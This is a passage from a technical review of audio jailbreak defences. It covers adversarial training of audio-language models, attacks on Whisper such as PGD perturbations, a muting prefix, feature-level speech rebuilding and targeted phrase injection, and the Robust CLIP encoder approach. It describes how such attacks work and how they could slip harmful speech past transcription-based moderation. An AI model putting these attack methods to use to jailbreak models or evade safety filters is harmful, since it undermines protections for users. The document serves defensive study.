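$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta \in S} L\big(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y_{\text{aff}}\big)\Big].$$

In the paper's formula, the attacker and the trainer both lower the loss on the agreement, which taken literally would train the model to comply. The pseudocode uses the refusal in the step that updates the weights, so the formula is almost certainly a mistake. The pseudocode also has a mistake. It starts an adversarial epoch whenever the epoch number is divisible by a setting that the paper gives as 1. Every whole number is divisible by 1, so a program that followed the pseudocode exactly would never train on the helpful recordings. Anyone repeating the experiment has to follow the paper's prose description instead.

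Even with the formula corrected, the method differs from the standard form by Mądry and colleagues, in which the attacker maximizes the same loss that the trainer minimizes. Alexos and colleagues use two losses. Their attacker searches for audio that makes the model agree, and the trainer teaches the model to refuse when given whatever audio the search produces. The search would not target a perturbation that could weaken the refusal without leading to "Sure".

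The small harmful dataset keeps the method's computation manageable. Training the larger model for 50 adversarial epochs on 6,600 recordings, with 50 attack steps per recording in each epoch, takes 16.5 million attack steps, and every step requires a gradient through the whole system. Attacking the 160,000 helpful recordings as well would have multiplied that number by about 25. Alexos and colleagues trained on eight graphics processors with 24 gigabytes of memory each.

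They also saved memory with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a weight matrix $W$ as it is and learns a small addition to it:

$$W' = W + s\,BA.$$

$B$ and $A$ are thin matrices, with an inner dimension of 16 in this experiment, and $s$ is a fixed scaling factor. For a 2,000 by 2,000 matrix, which has 4 million weights, training learns only the 64,000 weights in $B$ and $A$.

Alexos and colleagues do not say which parts of the model received these additions, or whether any encoder weights changed during adversarial training. The earlier Amazon models had a frozen encoder, and this one may have too. The experiment therefore can't show that the encoder became more robust, since the language model may instead have learned to refuse despite receiving distorted vectors.

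### Safety rates under attack

In the main test, the attack ran for 50 steps with a step size of 0.001, the strongest tried. The larger model had been trained against the same setting. Every safety rate in the table corresponds to a whole number of responses out of 66.

| Language model | Training after the base stage | Helpful recordings | Safety rate | Safe responses (of 66) | Relevance rate | Average steps to success |
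|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800M | none | 160,000 | 4.5% | 3 | 53% | 5 |
| 800M | safety fine-tuning | 160,000 | 7.6% | 5 | 69% | 13 |
| 800M | adversarial | 25,000 | 25.8% | 17 | 75% | 18 |
| 800M | adversarial | 50,000 | 33.3% | 22 | 79% | 19 |
| 800M | adversarial | 160,000 | 19.7% | 13 | 81% | 14 |
| 3B | none | 160,000 | 12.1% | 8 | 78% | 8 |
| 3B | safety fine-tuning | 160,000 | 48.5% | 32 | 83% | 17 |
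| 3B | adversarial | 25,000 | 18.2% | 12 | 77% | 19 |
| 3B | adversarial | 50,000 | 60.6% | 40 | 84% | 23 |
| 3B | adversarial | 160,000 | 71.2% | 47 | 86% | 19 |

Adversarial training raised the 3-billion-parameter model's safe responses from 32, the number achieved with safety fine-tuning, to 47. The 800-million-parameter model's safe responses rose from 5 to at most 22. Alexos and colleagues report these gains as relative improvements of 45% to 300%, but the 300% figure is so high mainly because the smaller model started with only 5 safe responses. Two thirds of its responses were still unsafe after the best training run.

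The advantage of adversarial training over safety fine-tuning was smaller against weaker attacks. When the attack used steps of 0.00005 instead of 0.001, the 3-billion-parameter model's safety rate was 93.9% after adversarial training and 81.2% after safety fine-tuning. With no attack, the rates were 100% and 97.0%, compared with 59.1% for the base model. The adversarial epochs never included an unaltered harmful request, so the refusals learned on altered audio carried over to clean audio from the same source.

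Without an attack, the smaller model's rates were 48.4% for the base version, 85.3% after safety fine-tuning and 90.7% after adversarial training. The last two don't correspond to whole numbers of requests out of 66, so Alexos and colleagues may have measured them on a different number of requests. They conclude that adding speech did not make the models less safe than text-only versions, but the text-only 800-million-parameter model scored 91.2%, above both trained speech versions.

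Alexos and colleagues argue that their training also makes successful jailbreaks take more work. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the average number of steps to a success rose from 17 after safety fine-tuning to 19 after adversarial training, a difference that hardly matters to an attacker with a copy of the weights. The average is also a poor measure of the defence, because it apparently leaves out attacks that never succeed. The model with a safety rate of 18.2% and the one with 71.2% have the same average of 19. If we count each failed attack as 50 steps, the averages become about 33 for safety fine-tuning and 41 for adversarial training. This larger difference comes almost entirely from the greater number of failed attacks.

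### How much the helpful recordings contributed

The amount of helpful data affected the larger model's safety rate more than the choice between the two kinds of safety training. With 25,000 helpful recordings, adversarial training gave a safety rate of 18.2%, below the 48.5% from safety fine-tuning. Adversarial training's rate rose to 60.6% with 50,000 recordings and 71.2% with all 160,000. The smaller model did best with 50,000. Alexos and colleagues suggest that it overfitted to the full set, although the difference between 22 and 13 safe responses could also be due to chance.

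The helpful data may also have contained refusals, which could explain why training on more of it made the model better at refusing. Alexos and colleagues describe their text-only models as fine-tuned for safety on the text of this same dataset, which would make little sense if it had no safety examples. The dataset is also the same size (160,000 recordings, 150 hours) as the one in the 2024 study, which Peri and colleagues built from both general and safety-aligned instructions. If the two are the same or similar, a larger helpful set gave the model more refusals to learn from. However, the base model's safety rate on clean requests was only 59.1%, while Peri and colleagues' comparable FLAN-T5 model reached 97.5% on their own questions, which is some evidence against this explanation.

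Every run lasted 100 epochs, so a smaller dataset also meant less training. Fifty epochs on 25,000 recordings give the model 1.25 million helpful examples, compared with 8 million for the full set. Some of the improvement may come from this extra training, which could have helped the model understand speech in general. Peri and colleagues saw a similar effect when they added spoken general instructions to the training of their FLAN-T5 model. Its safety rate rose from 92.2% to 97.5%, and its helpfulness on harmless questions rose from 24% to 42%. But the same addition lowered the safety rate from 91.9% to 84.2% in the version of Mistral that had already received safety training in text.

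The helpful data may also confound the main comparison. Alexos and colleagues mention only harmful recordings when they describe safety fine-tuning, while adversarial training alternated between harmful and helpful ones. The table lists the full helpful set for safety fine-tuning as well, but that may refer to the base stage, which used it for every model. If safety fine-tuning had no helpful epochs, the two methods differed in their data as well as in the use of an attack during training, so the gain of 15 responses can't all be credited to the attack. A fair control would alternate unaltered harmful recordings with the same helpful data for the same number of epochs. This is the experiment most worth adding, given how strongly the helpful data affected the larger model.

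### How far to trust 71.2%

The test is small, so chance could have affected the results considerably. Adversarial training produced 47 safe responses out of 66, with a 95% confidence interval (Wilson's method) of about 59% to 81%. Safety fine-tuning produced 32, with an interval of about 37% to 60%. The difference of 23 points has an interval of roughly 6 to 39 points if we treat the two sets of responses as independent. Adversarial training probably did beat this version of safety fine-tuning on requests of this kind, but the size of the advantage is very uncertain. These intervals also exclude variation between training runs, and Alexos and colleagues report only one result for each configuration.

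A language model judged whether the responses were safe. When four people labelled 100 question-and-response pairs, 25 each, the judge had caught only 65% of the responses they considered unsafe. In the main test, it flagged 19 of the adversarially trained model's responses. If it caught the same share of unsafe responses there and raised no false alarms, the true number would be about 29, and the safety rate would fall from 71% to 56%. The same correction would lower the rate after safety fine-tuning from 48.5% to about 21%, widening the gap between the methods.

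But that correction can't be right for every model. The judge flagged 58 of the base model's 66 responses, and dividing by 0.65 gives 89 unsafe responses, more than the total. Either the judge caught a larger share of the base model's unsafe responses, or it also flagged some safe ones. Alexos and colleagues argue that using one judge for all models keeps the comparison fair, but this holds only if the judge makes similar errors on each.

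Peri and colleagues saw models begin with a refusal and then give the harmful content anyway. Training that rewards a refusal could make such mixed responses more common, and a judge might count them as safe because they start with a refusal. Breaking down the human labels by model would help show whether this happens.

#### Voices and harmless requests

All 66 test requests used synthetic voices. Alexos and colleagues say that no public collection of people reading jailbreak questions was available, although Peri and colleagues had recorded 360 clips of harmful questions for the earlier study. The bigger problem is that the harmful and helpful recordings came from different synthesizers. An in-house system read the helpful instructions, while two public synthesizers, XTTS and Bark, read the harmful requests for both training and testing, so a model could lower its training loss by learning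 to refuse anything in a Bark voice.

The altered audio offers a similar shortcut. In training, every perturbed recording had a refusal as its target, so the model could have learned to refuse whenever it heard a certain kind of faint noise, whatever the words were. It can't have relied on noise alone, because it also refused all the clean harmful requests, but those were in the familiar voices. There is no evidence that the model used either shortcut. A good test would use harmless questions in the same voices, with and without a perturbation, and count how many the model refuses.

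The relevance rate rose to 86% with adversarial training, but Alexos and colleagues computed it on the attacked harmful requests, so it doesn't measure usefulness on harmless ones. In the 2024 study, the judge was told to count a refusal on safety grounds as relevant, and the later study used a similar procedure. A model that refused every question could therefore score well on both safety and relevance. Peri and colleagues had measured helpfulness separately on 100 harmless questions. Alexos and colleagues report no such score and no benign refusal rate, so we don't know whether their best model remained useful.

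The two rates limit how many safe responses could have come from misheard questions. If 71.2% of responses were safe and 86% were relevant, at least 57% must have been both. Up to 9 of the 47 safe responses could therefore have been irrelevant, like the answer about lending money in the earlier study.

#### The strength of the attack

Following Peri and colleagues, Alexos and colleagues dropped the projection step of PGD, which normally keeps the perturbation within a fixed limit. They explain that perturbations stayed above 50 dB without it. The step size and number of steps still limit the perturbation, since 50 steps of 0.001 can't move any sample by more than 0.05. But changing either setting changes that limit, so comparisons across these settings also compare different perturbation limits.

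The 50 dB figure is hard to reconcile with the strongest attack. If speech has a typical amplitude of 0.1, as in the earlier example, moving every sample by 0.001 once already gives a ratio of 40 dB. The figure could be right if the recordings used a larger amplitude scale, but Alexos and colleagues don't state the scale or give the loudness for each step size. Their strongest attack may have been more audible than the paper implies.

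Its success rate also seems low next to the earlier results. Peri and colleagues jailbroke a safety-trained FLAN-T5-XL model on 95.2% of clips with at most 100 steps of 0.00001, which could change each sample by no more than 0.001. Alexos and colleagues allowed changes of up to 0.0025 in their weakest attack, and their safety fine-tuned model of the same size still gave safe responses 81.2% of the time. If both studies used the same amplitude scale, the later attack succeeded much less often even though it could change the audio more.

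Differences in the recordings, the safety data or the judges could explain this. The stopping rule could also explain it, since Peri and colleagues ended the attack at the first unsafe and relevant response, and an evaluation of only the response after the last step would miss earlier successes. The 71.2% safety rate is for one attack, and a better search could lower it.

Alexos and colleagues checked for this by running the attack for up to 100 steps, by which point the safety rates of most models had levelled off. But doubling the step size from 0.0005 to 0.001 still reduced the adversarially trained model's safety rate from 77.3% to 71.2%, and the paper doesn't report results for larger step sizes. It also doesn't show how the model would respond to an attacker who aims for an opening other than agreement, or who designs the attack around the defence, as Peri and colleagues had done with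 their own noise-based defence.

### Later work

Independent replication would be difficult. Peri and colleagues withheld their training data and models because of the risk of misuse, and the later study relied on an in-house speech synthesizer. Later comparisons of defences have left the method out. In their 2026 survey, Feng and colleagues describe it as an improvement on standard alignment but object that defences of this type need costly fine-tuning and large amounts of data. Their own experiments tested two other defences, a separate classifier that screens the input and a protective system prompt. *AEGIS* (2026) compares its defence on Qwen2-Audio with four others, two of which involve training, but not with the Amazon method.

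Other researchers have looked for ways to avoid retraining. In *SPIRIT*, Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues (2025) found that white-box audio attacks reached 100% success in some cases. Their defence alters the model's internal activity while it produces an answer. Jin and colleagues also developed a defence specifically for audio-language models. They note that earlier studies had found defences borrowed from work on older audio attacks and text jailbreaks largely ineffective.

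*Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness of Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Dialogue Models* (Shamsaie and Modarressi, 2026) is the closest later test of adversarial training. Its target is a 7-billion-parameter voice agent that listens and speaks at the same time and converts incoming sound into discrete tokens. The attacker plays a three-second sound before a harmful request and must keep the perturbation below the masking threshold, the level below which the surrounding sound hides it from a listener. The same sound must work for every request in a category.

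This attack succeeded on 76.2% of 520 harmful requests against the undefended agent. Training with random Gaussian noise reduced the rate to 33.0%, and adversarial training with ten-step PGD reduced it to 15.8%. Shamsaie and Modarressi's method, which trains with random noise shaped to the masking threshold and to the agent's internal codes, reduced it to 9.1%. Adversarial training took 3.4 times as long as ordinary training, compared with 1.4 times for their method.

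The result supports adversarial training as a defence against optimized jailbreaks, and it comes from a larger model and many more test requests than the Amazon study used. But it doesn't replicate that study's refusal training. Shamsaie and Modarressi trained on 3,118 hours of ordinary conversation and mention no harmful requests paired with refusals, so their adversarial training probably taught the agent to keep its normal behaviour when the sound changed. They also built the adversarially trained version as a baseline for their own method, so they had less reason to tune it well.

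Random noise worked far better here than against the targeted transcription attacks in Pizzi and colleagues' experiments. This may be largely because the attack sound must work on many different requests. It can't exploit the details of each recording, which may make it easier to disrupt. The agent also converts sound into discrete tokens, which may help by discarding changes too small to move a vector from one token to another.

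## Adversarially trained Whisper, and an attack outside its training budget

Adversarial training can also be applied to a speech recognizer alone, teaching it to produce the correct transcript despite an attack. In June 2026, Liao and colleagues tested this on Whisper-small in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*. Their trained models withstood most attacks that add noise to a recording, but an attack that altered the speech in another way still raised word error rates to around 70%. These models only transcribe speech, so the results don't measure jailbreaks.

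### Four versions of adversarial training

Liao and colleagues compared four training variants, which they identified only by name and by citations to earlier work. The standard variant is cross-entropy adversarial training, which applies Mądry and colleagues' method to the usual transcription loss.

We can mostly guess what the other three do from their names. Decoding-trajectory training presumably accounts for the whole sequence of tokens that Whisper generates. Dynamic margin weighting appears to come from work on image classifiers that gives more weight to examples the model only just gets right. For translation-invariant training, the paper cites a method for attacking image classifiers but doesn't explain how it became a defence for speech.

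The paper also does not report the perturbation budget used in training, the number of attack steps, the number of epochs, or which weights the training changed. The last omission matters most for audio-language models, which reuse Whisper's encoder and discard its decoder. If the training mainly changed the decoder, these models would gain little.

### What the training stopped

Liao and colleagues tested the models on 999 LibriSpeech recordings and on the test set of AISHELL-1, a collection of about 170 hours of Mandarin speech. For Mandarin, they report the character error rate, which counts wrong characters instead of wrong words.

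Three of the attacks, PGD and its refinements MI-FGSM and VMI-FGSM, add a perturbation to the whole recording. MI-FGSM carries momentum from one step to the next, and VMI-FGSM also uses gradients at nearby points so that the perturbation works better on other models. SlothSpeech, another waveform attack, is designed to slow a recognizer by making it produce long transcripts. The muting prefix is the 0.64-second sound from *Muting Whisper* that makes Whisper output nothing. Raina and colleagues computed one for each of eight Whisper models, and each silenced its model on more than 97% of LibriSpeech test recordings. The last row for each language shows Liao and colleagues' own attack, which changes speech features instead of adding noise.

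| Language | Attack | Undefended | Cross-entropy | Decoding-trajectory | Margin weighting | Translation-invariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (word error rate, %) | none | 4.75 | 5.72 | 5.70 | 5.86 | 5.81 |
| | PGD | 61.06 | 8.69 | 8.13 | 9.61 | 9.80 |
| | MI-FGSM | 77.65 | 16.20 | 16.98 | 16.86 | 16.85 |
| | VMI-FGSM | 78.84 | 30.29 | 30.91 | 34.48 | 39.14 |
| | SlothSpeech | 39.50 | 9.38 | 8.71 | 9.26 | 9.38 |
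| | muting prefix | 99.52 | 6.11 | 6.09 | 5.94 | 6.04 |
| | feature attack | 75.43 | 71.26 | 67.23 | 70.61 | 70.63 |
| Mandarin (character error rate, %) | none | 6.29 | 5.51 | 5.87 | 5.66 | 5.22 |
| | PGD | 69.01 | 15.08 | 14.86 | 15.19 | 17.39 |
| | MI-FGSM | 79.87 | 23.29 | 23.72 | 28.33 | 23.25 |
| | VMI-FGSM | 80.36 | 31.26 | 31.90 | 35.58 | 40.39 |
| | SlothSpeech | 53.11 | 14.33 | 11.26 | 8.43 | 9.82 |
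| | muting prefix | 94.47 | 5.93 | 6.05 | 5.87 | 5.41 |
| | feature attack | 72.25 | 66.57 | 66.10 | 66.07 | 65.49 |

Standard cross-entropy training cut the English error rate under PGD from 61.06% to 8.69%, and under VMI-FGSM, the strongest attack on the speech waveform, from 78.84% to 30.29%. Under the muting prefix, the error rate had been 99.52%, because an empty transcript counts every word as deleted. Training cut it to 6.11%, slightly above the rate on clean speech. The clean English error rate rose from 4.75% to 5.72%. The three other variants brought no clear improvement, and each had a higher error rate under VMI-FGSM.

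These waveform attacks weren't especially quiet. Liao and colleagues tuned each attack for strength while keeping its predicted sound quality above a minimum score. For PGD and MI-FGSM, they ended up with a cap of 0.02 per sample, the largest they tried. The prefix has the same cap.

### Attacks replayed from another model

Liao and colleagues computed every English attack on the undefended Whisper-small, then played the same altered audio to the trained models. The undefended column therefore measures white-box attacks, while the other four measure transfer attacks. Some of the difference may not be due to robustness, because a perturbation often works less well on a model other than the one it was computed on.

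The VMI-FGSM results hint at this. VMI-FGSM raised the undefended model's error rate to 79%, compared with 61% for PGD, but on the model with standard adversarial training, the error rate under VMI-FGSM was more than three times that under PGD. Since VMI-FGSM's refinements are meant to improve transfer, PGD's poor result on the trained model probably reflects poor transfer as well as good training. A white-box attack on the trained model would likely do more damage than either, but the paper doesn't include one.

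The muting prefix depends even more on the model. Raina and colleagues found that a prefix computed on Whisper-tiny muted 0.0% of recordings on the base, small and medium sizes, as did a prefix computed on the medium size when tried on the smaller ones. They argue that the end-of-transcript token has no real sound, so each prefix exploits something particular to one model. A fine-tuned Whisper-small is much closer to the original Whisper-small than another size is, but any further training might still have broken the prefix. The 6.11% therefore shows that the old prefix stopped working, but not that an attacker couldn't compute a new one.

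A model with ordinary fine-tuning would have helped to separate these effects. *TransferBreaker* (Nafez and colleagues, October 2026) included one. The researchers fine-tuned four public recognizers, two of them Whisper models, on about 30 hours each of Polish, Portuguese and Arabic, then tested them with perturbations computed on the public versions. Averaged over the twelve combinations of model and language, the word error rate under attack was 136.0% for the public models, 92.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and 42.8% after standard adversarial fine-tuning. Nearly half of the total drop therefore came from ordinary fine-tuning.

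That share may not apply to Liao and colleagues' English models. Part of the drop in the newer study comes from public models' error rates exceeding 100%, often because Whisper invented text. In one example, it transcribed a Portuguese sentence about a late train as a credit for volunteer subtitlers followed by thanks for watching. Ordinary fine-tuning also gave little protection, even with much more data. After fine-tuning on 1,000 hours of Polish parliamentary speech, the error rate under replayed attacks was still about 82%, only 4 to 5 percentage points lower than after 30 hours.

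#### The Mandarin improvement

Adversarial training seemed to help on clean Mandarin speech, where the character error rate fell from 6.29% to 5.51% under the standard variant. But Liao and colleagues trained these models on AISHELL-1's training set, which closely resembles its test set. The paper doesn't make clear whether the undefended model is the public Whisper-small or the version they fine-tuned on the smaller development set to compute the attacks. Either way, the defended models had more training on this kind of recording.

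Comparing an adversarially fine-tuned model only with the public model can hide a loss of accuracy, as Nafez and colleagues' results for Whisper-medium in Polish show. The public model had a word error rate of 15.3% on clean speech, and adversarial fine-tuning lowered it to 12.9%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data lowered it to 9.6%, so the adversarial version's error rate was 3.3 percentage points higher than it would have been with ordinary fine-tuning. The Mandarin result could hide a similar loss. The English result could too, because the defended English models were apparently also trained on LibriSpeech.

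### Robust to the public model's attacks, or to any attack?

Nafez and colleagues also ran the white-box test. The table gives their word error rates for Whisper-medium in Polish, with perturbations at a signal-to-noise ratio of 27 dB.

| Training | Clean speech | Attack computed on the public model | Attack computed on the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (public model) | 15.3% | 118.1% | 118.1% |
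| ordinary fine-tuning | 9.6% | 86.7% | not reported |
| standard adversarial fine-tuning | 12.9% | 44.0% | 57.0% |
| adversarial fine-tuning against the public model | 11.0% | 22.4% | 65.8% |
| TransferBreaker | 12.0% | 24.2% | 57.5% |

Standard adversarial fine-tuning did 13 to 20 points worse when the attacker had the model's own weights, across the four combinations tested with and without that access. If Liao and colleagues' models behave similarly, the 30.29% figure underestimates the damage VMI-FGSM could do to the standard variant with full access.

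The fourth row of the table, the only method that relies wholly on the public model, is the clearest warning against judging a defence by replayed attacks. Here the perturbations for training came from the frozen public model instead of the model in training. This gave the lowest error rate under the replayed attack and the highest of the three defences under the white-box one. A first-order approximation explains why. Standard adversarial fine-tuning penalizes sensitivity to every sample, as in the earlier linear model. Training against the public model minimizes roughly

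$$L_t + \epsilon\,\big\langle \nabla_x L_t,\ \mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L_b)\big\rangle,$$

where $L_t$ is the loss of the model in training, $L_b$ the loss of the public model and $\epsilon$ a small cap per sample. This penalizes sensitivity only along the one direction that does most harm to the public model. The trained model can remain sensitive in other directions, and an attacker with its weights can find them.

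TransferBreaker, the full method, alternates at random between these perturbations and others computed from the gradients of both models. It also adds a penalty on the encoder's output,

$$\frac{1}{d}\,\big\|h_t(x+\delta) - h_b(x)\big\|_2^2.$$

Here $h_t(x+\delta)$ is what the encoder being trained outputs for the perturbed recording, $h_b(x)$ is what the public encoder outputs for the clean one, and $d$ is the number of values compared. For Polish Whisper-medium, adding this penalty lowered the error rate under the replayed attack from 28.4% to 24.2%. Over all twelve combinations, the method's error rate was 27.8%, compared with 42.8% for standard adversarial fine-tuning, though each epoch took about 1.8 times as long.

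Under white-box attacks, the two methods were within 0.6 points of each other in every combination tested. In an intermediate case, the attacker knows the method and trains a substitute model with it. Perturbations from the substitute raised the Polish error rate to 44.1% when it was trained on other public speech and to 48.6% when it was trained on the same data. Most of the advantage over standard training therefore depends on the attacker using the public model as it is. Nafez and colleagues report no variation between training runs, but the 15-point gap under replayed attacks recurs, with some variation in size, across all three languages and all four recognizers.

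### Speech rebuilt from altered features

Liao and colleagues' feature attack doesn't add a perturbation to the waveform. A speech encoder $E$, separate from Whisper's, turns the recording $x$ into feature vectors that describe its sounds. The attack shifts these vectors, and a vocoder $V$, a network that generates audio from such vectors, produces a new recording. The attacker can choose any recording in the set

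$$\big\{\,V(E(x)+\delta)\;:\;\|\delta\|_F \le \rho\,\|E(x)\|_F\,\big\}.$$

The paper sets $\rho = 0.1$, so the shift can be at most a tenth as large as the features. Ordinary adversarial training for audio instead covers recordings $x+\delta$ in which no sample changes by more than $\epsilon$.

A new recording can sound almost the same as the old one and still lie far outside the waveform budget. Take a pure tone with frequency $f$ and amplitude $A$. Delaying it by a time $\tau$ changes individual samples by up to

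$$2A\,|\sin(\pi f \tau)|.$$

Delaying a 200 Hz tone of amplitude 0.1 by a quarter of a millisecond, or four samples, changes the waveform by about 0.031. That exceeds a cap of 0.02, though a listener wouldn't notice the delay. A vocoder generates every sample anew, so its output need not match the original timing this closely.

Exceeding the waveform budget doesn't cause errors by itself. When Liao and colleagues rebuilt the speech without the part of the attack that seeks transcription errors, the word error rate was only 6.6%. The full attack causes errors by searching the recordings it can produce for ones that Whisper gets wrong. Standard adversarial training had lowered the loss on waveform perturbations, but that doesn't guarantee robustness to these recordings. It reduced the word error rate under the attack only from 75.43% to 71.26%.

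But the budget can't be the whole explanation. The muting prefix adds sound before the speech instead of changing the speech, so training on small changes to the speech presumably didn't cover it either, yet the prefix failed on the trained models. One difference is that the feature attack transfers well. It produced error rates of 42.12% on an undefended wav2vec 2.0 recognizer and 39.80% on HuBERT, another recognizer that first learns from unlabelled speech, while most of the waveform attacks had little effect on either. It may alter properties of speech that many recognizers depend on. Testing a model trained on feature attacks would help distinguish the two explanations, but Liao and colleagues leave such training to future work.

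Training on waveform perturbations can help with some changes outside its budget. When Nafez and colleagues compressed the Polish recordings with a telephone codec, the error rate rose from 12.0% to 15.6% for the TransferBreaker version of Whisper-medium and from 9.6% to 17.8% for the ordinarily fine-tuned version. But they didn't optimize the compression against the model or test an optimized attack on speech features, so we don't know whether their defence would resist such an attack.

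Liao and colleagues also tried four defences that filter or rebuild the audio before it reaches Whisper. The feature attack still caused English error rates of 57% to 79%. The Mandarin figures for these defences look unreliable, because with one defence the error rate was 27.67% on clean speech but 5.96% on speech with the muting prefix.

#### Can people still understand the speech?

Ten volunteers listened to the altered recordings to check whether the words were still intelligible, since a high error rate would mean little if they weren't. The volunteers judged 86% of the pairs of original and altered clips indistinguishable, and they noticed no significant distortion in 92% of the altered clips played alone. Their transcripts had a word error rate of 5.47%, compared with 71% to 75% for Whisper. Liao and colleagues report no human error rate for the original clips, but the gap is so large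 that this hardly matters. The feature attack also scored better than the additive waveform attacks on automatic measures of sound quality, so it didn't succeed by distorting the speech more.

A small over-the-air test used 100 English sentences from three speakers, played through a loudspeaker indoors and re-recorded on smartphones. The word error rate was 7.45% for the ordinary recordings and 78.23% for the altered ones, so the attack evidently still works after playback and re-recording, at least in this setting. The paper calls the result preliminary and doesn't specify whether the recognizer had any adversarial training.

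### From failed transcription to jailbreaks

The feature attack makes the correct transcript unlikely, and any wrong transcript counts as a success. A jailbreak has to make the model comply with a harmful request, which is a much narrower outcome. An audio-language model that can't recognize the words may give a harmless answer. The 71.26% figure therefore doesn't estimate the attack success rate against an audio-language model with this encoder.

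Low error rates after adversarial training are equally weak evidence of safety. Training a model to transcribe correctly doesn't teach it to refuse. It might still help indirectly by making the encoder's vectors harder to push towards a compliant answer, but Liao and colleagues measured only transcripts. Nafez and colleagues constrained the encoder's output but, like Liao and colleagues, tested only attacks in which any wrong transcript counts as a success. They point out that a strong enough guarantee against every wrong transcript would also rule out one chosen by the attacker, but acknowledge that they offer no such guarantee.

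The experiment gives a reason to doubt that refusal training on waveform perturbations would protect against other changes to the sound. Alexos and colleagues, for example, trained and tested their models on perturbations added to the waveform, so their 71.2% safety rate doesn't measure safety against rebuilt speech. None of these studies tested whether altered speech features can turn a refusal into compliance.

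A failed transcript can also create a safety problem without a jailbreak. Some services moderate speech by transcribing it and checking the text, and Raina and colleagues warn that muting Whisper could let harmful speech past such a check. The feature attack might do the same, since people understand the altered speech but the recognizer gets most of it wrong. If a voice assistant used this kind of filter, a harmful request could pass it and reach the audio-language model. The request would work only if the model could correctly interpret speech that the filter's recognizer had transcribed wrongly, which is less likely if both use Whisper's encoder.

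## Training only the encoder to keep its output stable

The adversarially trained Whisper models in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* learned to transcribe perturbed speech, but the training may have changed mainly the decoder, which audio-language models don't use. A developer could instead train only the encoder, so that perturbing the audio barely changes its output. The new encoder would replace the original in an existing audio-language model, without changes to the connector or language model. This approach works fairly well for images but is largely untested for speech. The closest audio experiments used recordings of environmental sounds.

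### An attack that needs only the encoder

Ziv and colleagues made Qwen2-Audio transcribe phrases they had chosen, with access only to its encoder, which comes from Whisper large-v3. Their perturbation for "Unlock the door" succeeded on 97.7% of telephone-style recordings in three English accents and on 85.5% of one-second recordings of single words. "Hey Qwen" was the hardest phrase, succeeding on 61.0% of the one-second recordings even though other spellings of the name were accepted. Random noise under the same cap of 0.02 per sample never produced any of the phrases.

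Leaving out the language model also halved the attack's memory use and made each step run 3.7 times as fast.

Because many audio-language models share Whisper's encoder, a weakness in it could affect many products. But Ziv and colleagues attacked only one audio-language model, so they didn't test whether the same perturbation works on another model with the same encoder. They suggest adversarial training of the encoder as one possible defence, but they didn't test any defences.

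### The Robust CLIP objective

CLIP is an image encoder that many vision-language models use in the way audio-language models use Whisper's. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, trained a replacement for it with the objective

$$\min_{\phi}\; \sum_i \;\max_{\|z-x_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \big\|\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{org}}(x_i)\big\|_2^2 .$$

Here $x_i$ is a training image, $z$ is a version of it within the perturbation budget $\epsilon$, $\phi_{\text{org}}$ is the original encoder, and $\phi$ is the new encoder, which starts as a copy of the original. The inner maximization finds the altered image for which the new encoder's output is farthest from the original encoder's output on the unaltered image. The outer minimization changes the new encoder's weights to reduce that distance.

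For each training image, the original encoder, whose weights never change, converts the image into a vector. PGD then alters the image in ten steps to push the new encoder's output as far as possible from that vector, changing each pixel by at most 4/255 of the full brightness range. PGD has to start from a slightly altered image because the two encoders are identical at the start of training, so the distance and its gradient are both zero for the original image. Finally, the program holds the altered image fixed and adjusts the new encoder's weights to bring its output closer to the original vector.

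The training needs no labels because the target is the original encoder's own output. The photograph doesn't have to be labeled as containing a train, and speech wouldn't need a transcript. The language model can stay frozen because it receives nearly the same vectors as before for the unaltered image. That image is one of the permitted versions $z$, so its distance is small whenever the largest distance is small.

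An earlier method, TeCoA, used labels to train CLIP to classify perturbed images correctly. Its loss depended only on the direction of the output vector, so the vector's length could change freely. Vision-language models use the length too, and they gave worse answers with TeCoA's encoder even on ordinary images.

A stable encoder should also make an attack like the one on Qwen2-Audio harder. Let $H$ be the original encoder's output for the phrase that the attacker wants. By the triangle inequality,

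$$\|\phi(x+\delta)-H\| \;\ge\; \|\phi_{\text{org}}(x)-H\| - \|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\| .$$

If the outputs for the user's recording and the attacker's phrase are 10 units apart, and no permitted perturbation moves the new encoder's output more than 2 units from the original, the perturbed recording's output stays at least 8 units from the phrase's output.

An attacker who also has the language model's weights might still be able to exploit the remaining 2 units. The training objective penalizes errors in every direction equally, but the language model may be very sensitive to some of them. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that a small distance between the outputs limits changes in CLIP's similarity scores between images and text, but they have no such bound for a language model's answers.

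### What it achieved with images

Schlarmann and colleagues trained the encoder for two passes through ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, without using the labels. They estimate that this took about 0.2% of the computation of CLIP's original training. They then put the new encoder into LLaVA-1.5, an openly available vision-language model, without retraining anything else. Higher caption scores in the table mean closer agreement with captions written by people.

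| Image test with LLaVA-1.5 | Original CLIP | Robust CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Caption score, unaltered images | 115.5 | 102.4 |
| Caption score under attack, 4/255 | 3.1 | 40.9 |
| Questions answered correctly, unaltered images | 74.5% | 68.3% |
| Questions answered correctly under attack, 4/255 | 0.0% | 30.5% |
| Attacker's chosen sentence produced, 4/255 | 150 of 150 | 0 of 150 |
| Harmful prompts that succeeded, no perturbation | 12 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
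| Harmful prompts that succeeded, 16/255 | 24 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| Harmful prompts that succeeded, 64/255 | 36 of 40 | 23 of 40 |

The training stopped every attempt to make LLaVA produce a chosen sentence, even with 10,000 attack steps per image. It was much less successful at keeping captions and answers correct under attack.

In the jailbreak test, 13 of 40 harmful prompts succeeded against LLaVA with the stable encoder even without an attack, because the training didn't teach the model to refuse. Under attacks at 16/255, four times the training budget, the number stayed close to that level. Schlarmann and colleagues call this test preliminary and warn that better attacks might succeed more often.

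TeCoA's encoder resisted the jailbreaks about equally well, with 14 successes at 16/255 and 23 at 64/255. Matching the original output kept LLaVA more useful, since its caption score on unaltered images was only 88.3 with TeCoA. Even with Robust CLIP, LLaVA became worse at judging whether an object was in a picture. Its F1 score on that test, which combines missed objects and false alarms, fell from 84.5 to 76.3.

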